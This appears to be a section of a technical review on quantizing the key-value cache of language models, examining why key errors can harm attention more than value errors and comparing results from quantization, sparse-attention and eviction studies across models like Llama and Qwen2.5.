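Keys do not always need more bits than values. Qwen2.5 is the clearest counterexample. Under per-token rounding, it benefited more than any other model from giving extra bits to keys rather than values, but once Gupta and Li changed the key quantizer, it did better with the extra bits on values. The swap results also do not support the claim that the softmax makes a unit of key error more harmful than a unit of value error. In Ouro, a unit of value error was more harmful, and the comparison depends on how the model happens to divide its scale between queries and keys.

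The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that relative error damages keys more than values. Noise scaled to their size hurt keys far more than values in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and so did 8-bit floating-point rounding in Ouro. The Ouro result is cleaner because outlier channels don't enlarge the floating-point errors in other coordinates. In the Qwen test, they raised the single noise level applied to a whole layer. Both results describe particular trained models, and part of the effect may come from a component shared by all keys, which a better quantizer can remove before rounding. Comparable noise tests on Llama or OLMo would show whether the pattern is general.

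The best-supported claim based on attention itself is that a large enough key error changes which token a head reads, which no value error can do within the same head. This would explain why some advantage for keys remained in Qwen2.5's retrieval and Llama's LongBench scores after the quantizer improved, while ordinary text prediction showed none. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the swap tests recorded accuracy and acceptance but did not count how often heads switched to a different token. A quantizer that fits keys better could also shrink the remaining gaps further.

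## Attention sparsity and the function of individual heads

An error in the key of the highest-scoring token makes a head switch to another token only if it lowers that token's score by more than its margin over the runner-up. This margin varies between heads and between queries, so the same rounding can barely affect one head but make another attend to the wrong token.

### Concentrated and diffuse attention

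Attention is sparse, or concentrated, when a few tokens hold most of the weight, and diffuse when many tokens share it. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

Entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and log n when n tokens share the weight equally, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 tokens.

If a head reads only two tokens and their scores differ by m, the higher-scoring token gets weight p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), which changes with m at the rate p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 when the tokens split the weight evenly and 0.0099 when the higher-scoring token has 99 percent. A small score error therefore shifts the weights about 25 times as much in the first case as in the second.

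A larger error, however, can give the two tokens equal weight. If the leading token has 99 percent of the weight, its score is log 99, or about 4.6, higher than the other token's, so an error of that size removes the difference. The table gives the leading token's weight after an error lowers its score.

| Initial weight | Margin | Error of 1 | Error of 3 | Error of 4.6 | Error of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
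| 50% | 0 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 73% | 1 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 97.3% | 83.1% | 50.0% | 19.7% |

An error of 1 barely affects the concentrated head in the last row, but an error of 6 makes it attend mostly to the wrong token.

When many other tokens share the remaining attention, the top token can lose half its weight from an error much smaller than the one needed for another token to overtake it. Suppose one token has 99 percent of the weight and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The top token's margin over each of them is log 99,000, or about 11.5, so a route flip requires an error of that size. An error that reduces all these margins by only 4.6 halves the top token's weight, and the head then mixes the right value with the average of 1,000 irrelevant ones.

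A diffuse head has no dominant token for an error to displace, and independent errors on its many tokens partly cancel. The most exposed heads are those in which a few tokens with different values have nearly equal scores. Entropy doesn't identify these heads. It is 0.69 when two tokens split the weight evenly and 0.06 when one of them has 99 percent. Both figures are low compared with 6.9, the entropy of a head that spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens, but the first head is 25 times as sensitive as the second to a small error in the scores.

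### Why the small-error formula fails in Pythia-160M

Concentrated attention also explains why, in *HeadQ*, the variance of the score errors ranked damage to attention almost perfectly in five models but much less well in Pythia-160M. *HeadQ* traces the difference to a narrow set of low-entropy cases in which some 3-bit quantizers often changed which token received the most weight. In those cases, the weight lost by the original top token ranked the damage much better than the variance did.

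The two-token head shows how this can happen. Suppose the leader has 99 percent of the weight and its score is wrong by 6. The small-error formula puts the KL divergence at 0.18 whether the error raises or lowers the score. The true value is 0.05 if the score rises, because the leader already had nearly all the weight, and 1.55 if it falls, because the route flips. The formula therefore cannot rank a route flip above an error that changes almost nothing.

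*HeadQ* attributes another failure in the same model to route flips. The model's keys have a large shared component, which the plain block quantizer used in the test handles badly. When keys were rounded with that quantizer, even errors designed to be softmax-null changed the next-token probabilities, by an average KL divergence of 0.0062. That is more than twice the largest average for score-changing errors in GPT-2.

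The anomaly was much weaker in the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. *HeadQ* presents it as peculiar to one small model and does not claim that larger models are safer in general.

### Retrieval heads and streaming heads

Heads also differ in what they do. In 2024, Wu and colleagues described retrieval heads, which fetch specific information from far back in a text. *DuoAttention*, from the same year, contrasted them with streaming heads, which mostly attend to the first few tokens and recent ones.

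In *KVTuner*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) rounded the keys of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct per token while it worked on grade-school maths problems, and compared attention patterns before and after. The heads with the largest errors usually had non-sparse attention. Streaming heads, whose attention was very sparse, generally tolerated rounding better than retrieval heads. They also plotted a single token's attention in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that, with 4-bit or 2-bit storage, it missed important tokens or fell on the wrong ones.

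Larger margins in streaming heads could explain the difference between the two types. A streaming head attends to the same positions whatever the text, while a retrieval head must distinguish one distant token from others that resemble it. Li and colleagues did not measure margins, however, so this explanation is a guess.

They also state a lemma that only heads with sparse, concentrated attention are consistently robust to low-precision storage. In their proof, they identify two cases in which key errors leave the attention weights unchanged. Either every score shifts by the same amount, which they say does not normally happen, or a single token dominates so strongly that the others receive almost no weight.

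The proof treats the other tokens as negligible however large the errors are, although an error of 4.6 is enough to halve a weight of 99 percent. Its standard is also too strict for diffuse heads, whose weights can all change a little without much effect on the output.

*SpectrumKV* (2026) conjectures nearly the opposite, that when a model's average attention entropy falls below some threshold, 4-bit storage degrades the model in a way that the similarity between the rounded and original vectors cannot predict. It argues that if no score error exceeds η, no weight can change by more than a factor of e^(2η), and that the possible change in a head with |S| dominant tokens scales roughly as e^(2η)/|S|, so heads with fewer dominant tokens can change more. *SpectrumKV* uses this to explain why Qwen fails badly at 4 bits even though its rounded vectors stay closer to the originals than other models'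 do.

But the bound gives the largest possible change, which can be far from the typical change. The bound is highest when |S| is 1, yet a head with one strongly dominant token is least affected by small errors, because no other token's score is close. The two papers disagree partly because "low entropy" describes both that head and a head whose top two tokens have nearly equal scores.

Larger score errors could also explain Qwen's failure. Liang and colleagues found that the same number of key bits produced larger errors in Qwen models than in Llama. To show that concentration itself matters, an experiment would have to introduce score errors of equal size in heads with different entropy. Neither *KVTuner* nor *SpectrumKV* describes such a test.

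### Which layers and heads need precise keys

*KVTuner* also contains one of the broadest tests of swapping bit widths between keys and values. Li and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia text for nine models, using a library version of KIVI. All nine had lower perplexity with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values (K4V2) than with the reverse (K2V4). The table gives results for five of them.

| Model | 8-bit cache | K4V2 | K2V4 |
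|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.95 | 10.11 | 31.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.28 | 8.44 | 12.71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.60 | 12.28 | 151.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.56 | 149.15 | 1831.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.68 | 6.43 | 9.20 |

Most of the models tolerated 4-bit keys and degraded only at 2 bits. Qwen2.5-7B failed at 4 bits, although smaller and larger models in the same family did not.

The average error in the attention weights shows no such jump. In Llama-3.1-8B, with per-token rounding, it grew 13.9-fold when the keys went from 8 bits to 4, and 4.6-fold from 4 bits to 2. This is slightly slower than the growth of the rounding steps, which is 17-fold and 5-fold. Li and colleagues measured these errors one layer at a time, without letting them build up. The sudden rise in perplexity therefore probably comes from a minority of heads, or from errors that accumulate over layers and generated tokens.

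They also worked out which allocation produced the smallest output error in each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, K4V8 beat K8V4 in only one of 32 layers, the first, when they rounded keys per token, but in seven when they rounded keys per channel. In Qwen2.5-32B, switching from per-token to per-channel rounding raised the number from none to 24 of 64. This matches what Gupta and Li found for whole models, and means that even within one model some layers benefit more from precise values than from precise keys.

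Per-channel rounding does not protect every model, though. With KIVI at 4 bits for both keys and values, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 10.4 percent on six versions of the grade-school maths test, against 77.6 percent with an unrounded cache. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost almost no accuracy. Li and colleagues restored Qwen to 77.2 percent by choosing the precision of keys and values separately for each group of layers, at an average of 5.96 bits.

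That search is practical because the sensitive layers are mostly the same across prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reducing the keys from 4 bits to 2 in a group of ten sensitive layers lowered accuracy from 67 to 49.5 percent. *KVmix* (2025) likewise found that the damage from 2-bit keys or 2-bit values depends on the layer.

*HeadGuard* (2026) tested protecting individual heads in eight models that process both images and text. It stored the image keys of about one-eighth of the heads in 16 bits and the rest of the image cache in 2 bits. With a simple quantizer whose range runs from the smallest to the largest value, this raised the average score by 14.6 points over uniform 2-bit storage. Qwen2.5-VL improved from 0.366 to 0.751, but two Gemma models barely improved.

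Part of the gain may come from extra storage, since protecting those keys raised the estimated average from 2.25 to 3.11 bits per number. The gain also doesn't show that protecting the same heads' values would have helped less. With KIVI-style rounding, the same protection gained only 0.6 points, which fits the evidence that much of the damage to keys comes from quantizers that suit them poorly.

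When Deng and colleagues destroyed a single head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model answered between 0 and 1.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 18.0 percent with an undamaged cache. It is unclear whether this shows extreme dependence on individual heads, because they do not specify whether they destroyed the head in one layer or in all of them. Each layer of this model has only two key-value heads, so destroying one in every layer would destroy half the cache.

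When Deng and colleagues destroyed all of layer 14 or all of layer 27, the model lost little or no accuracy, so a head in one later layer could hardly have mattered so much. They used one random seed, tested four of 28 layers, and do not report damage to keys and values separately. They decline to conclude that early layers are less tolerant of damage.

### Attention sinks

Many heads put much of their attention weight on the first token or first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. A sink's value vector often has a small norm, so when the other tokens hold nothing useful, a head can put its weight on the sink and add little to the residual stream. One of Wang's models includes an extra slot for this purpose, with a value of exactly zero.

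An error in a sink's key changes the size of the head's output. Suppose the sink has 90 percent of the weight and a value of zero, and the other tokens have an average value r. The head's output is then 0.1r. If a key error lowers the sink's score by 1, the other tokens' share of the weight rises to 23 percent and the output becomes 0.23r. If the score falls by 2, the output becomes 0.45r. The output keeps its direction as long as the other scores are correct, but a head that should contribute almost nothing adds a substantial vector to the residual stream.

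An error in the sink's value reaches the output multiplied by 0.9. This is harmless if the error is proportional to the value's own short length. But if the sink shares a scale with tokens that have longer values, as in per-channel rounding, its rounding error can be as large as theirs, and almost all of it reaches the output.

Either error recurs at nearly every later step, because most queries attend to the sink. Several compression methods therefore keep the first tokens in high precision, as Feng and colleagues did in their noise tests. Li and colleagues caution that protecting fixed positions cannot keep retrieval heads working, since the tokens they need may be anywhere in the text.

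### Skipping values without skipping keys

Sparse attention methods speed up generation by reading only part of the cache at each step. A few always read the same positions, such as the sinks and the most recent tokens. Most choose tokens based on the current query, so they must estimate the scores from the keys or a summary of them. They can then skip the values whose weights are tiny. They cannot use the values to decide which keys to skip, because in standard attention a token's score does not depend on its value.

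Li (2026), in *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval*, takes this furthest, with a method that limits the error of every head at every step. It works in four stages:

1. It scans a 4-bit copy of every key outside the most recent part of the text and computes the highest score each key could have, given its rounding error.
2. It adds an independent random number to each score, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and selects the tokens whose total exceeds a threshold. It rechecks possible candidates with 8-bit and then exact keys.
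3. It reads the values of the selected tokens and estimates the head's output from them.
4. It calculates a limit on the error of this estimate, and lowers the threshold to select more tokens until the limit meets a target.

The random numbers make the selection proportional to attention. Let w be a token's weight relative to the leading token's, and let τ be the threshold on the same scale. The method always selects a token if w is at least τ, and otherwise selects it with probability w/τ. Each selected token below the threshold counts as if its relative weight were τ. For example, if 1,000 tokens each have w = 0.001 and τ is 0.01, the method selects about 100 of them and counts each as 0.01, for a total of about 1. The original 1,000 weights also sum to 1.

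Li tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The target error was 10 percent of the typical length of the values a head reads. The method read the values of only 0.42 to 2.7 percent of the tokens, and no error exceeded 2.9 percent. Scanning the keys alone took 16.4 percent of the memory traffic of ordinary attention, and this traffic grows with the length of the text.

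The output of attention is a weighted average of the values, so it can be estimated from a sample of them. Li proves that, at a suitable threshold, the number of values needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the length of the text. On Llama, the method read 443 values per head at 32,000 tokens and 601 at 128,000. Choosing the sample requires the weights, which come from the keys. Li leaves open whether an index could find the right tokens without scanning every key and still guarantee the result.

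This contrast concerns how many keys and values a head must read, not how much harm errors in them do. But the method does show one way to use imprecise keys safely. It bounds the error in each 4-bit score, so rounding can make it check extra tokens but not miss any. Ordinary attention on a 4-bit cache, with both keys and values rounded, uses the rounded scores directly. It moved a similar amount of data, but its 90th-percentile error was 2.6 to 5.3 times the method's.

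Some heads also required reading more tokens than others. With one fixed threshold for all heads, the method read more tokens than necessary in heads with concentrated attention and too few in heads with diffuse attention. Its 90th-percentile error was 2.4 to 9.6 times that of the version that adjusts to each head, though both read about the same number of tokens.

To test what diffuse attention contributes, Li compared the method with one that reads the same number of tokens per head but only those with the highest true scores. The task was to extract common words from a 32,000-token text, which requires information from the whole text.

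| Model | Full attention | Highest-scoring tokens only | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 12.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 44.4 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 34.4 | 74.4 |

Reading only the tokens with the highest attention scores cut task performance by about half, even though the method ranked the tokens perfectly. The many tokens with small weights mattered collectively. On Li's other tasks, the same method did as well as full attention, so a test that depends on a few tokens would not have shown the loss.

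Li also compared the length of each head's output with the typical length of the values it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the values were 3.6 times as long as the output in the median case. A key error changes the output in proportion to v_j − o. When o is this short, that difference is usually about as long as the value itself, so moving weight to the wrong token usually does harm. The output can be short because the values cancel one another or because of a sink. In the example above, the ratio would be 3.2 even if every token other than the sink had the same value.

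### Compression as a disturbance of routing

Other methods shrink the cache by deleting tokens permanently, which researchers call eviction. When a head loses a token, it loses both the key and the value, but the effect is the same as lowering that token's score to minus infinity. The remaining weights grow to fill the gap, and the output changes by

δo = −(p_j / (1 − p_j)) (v_j − o)

Eviction is therefore equivalent to an extreme key error. It shows how much routing a model can lose and still work, but not whether keys or values are more easily damaged.

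In *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) studied eviction in two Llama and three Qwen2.5 models. They wrote passages about invented people and things so that the models could not answer from memory, then evicted between 10 and 90 percent of the cache. Moderate eviction did little harm. On short biographies, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) above 90 until about 40 percent of the cache was gone. Near 90 percent eviction, all the models invented answers much more often.

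To explain the jump, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues measured the share of answer-bearing tokens that every head had lost, which they call the Global Eviction Ratio. It rose together with the rate of invented answers. Their argument is that a token stays accessible as long as at least one head keeps it. If k heads each keep it independently with probability p, at least one does so with probability

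1 − (1 − p)^k

If eight heads evict tokens independently, the probability that at least one head keeps a given token is 99.6 percent when each evicts half its tokens and 57 percent when each evicts nine-tenths. The actual probability is probably lower because the method scores tokens in the same way for all heads, so their evictions are not independent.

They describe the jump as a phase transition, but the data are not enough to support that claim. They tested no level above 90 percent, so the jump could be a threshold or part of a steep rise that continues beyond that level. A link between the two measures is plausible, since a model cannot copy a fact that no head can read, but both would rise with eviction even if they were unrelated.

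Sometimes a model failed even though some heads still held the relevant tokens. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues attribute these failures to too many heads attending to the same tokens. They identified the token each head weighted most and counted how many different tokens this gave in each layer. In Llama models, heads focused on the same tokens in early layers and on more varied tokens in later ones, while Qwen models showed the reverse. If most heads in a layer rely on one token and that token is lost, they must all shift to other tokens, and few heads are left to supply the missing information.

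That pattern might also make Qwen models more vulnerable to key errors, because their late layers would have fewer heads to compensate for a misdirected one. The experiments did not test this, because they deleted tokens rather than rounding or perturbing keys.

### Sharper attention and broader tasks

Deng and colleagues think key errors do harm by changing which token receives the most attention. They therefore expect a model with sharper attention to tolerate less key error, and they expect adding layers without sharpening attention to leave that tolerance unchanged. They also expect more tolerance in tasks whose answers depend on many tokens. They have not tested these predictions.

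The softmax algebra only partly supports the first prediction. Multiplying every query by the same factor sharpens attention but enlarges the margins and the score errors equally, so a key error that was too small to cause a route flip before is still too small afterwards. The table shows the leading token's weight in a two-token head with an initial margin of 1, for key errors that lower that token's score by half the margin and by 1.5 times the margin.

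| Queries multiplied by | No error | Half the margin | One and a half times the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 38% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 12% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 98% | 2% |

Sharpening attention makes a key error that exceeds the margin far more harmful, because the head moves almost all its weight to the wrong token. An error smaller than the margin eventually becomes almost harmless. A model with sharper attention should therefore tolerate less key error if its errors often exceed its margins, and more if they seldom do.

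The second prediction has some indirect support. In the per-channel tests by Gupta and Li, extra key bits helped Qwen2.5-1.5B pick out one record among many similar ones but not predict ordinary text. But the prediction should hold only for errors that vary from token to token and can cancel. Dropping all the low-scoring tokens shifts their weights in the same direction, and in Li's common-words test it did the most harm on the kind of task that Deng and colleagues expect to tolerate errors.

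Deng and colleagues also predict that a model should tolerate larger errors in its residual stream than in its keys, because the stream doesn't feed directly into a softmax. In preliminary runs, a model could still use shared stream vectors when their cosine similarity to its own was as low as about 0.90, while key substitution had collapsed near 0.995. The runs differed in their baselines and in how the vectors were shared, so this is not a controlled comparison. Errors in the stream also reach the softmax eventually, since every later layer computes its queries and keys from the stream.
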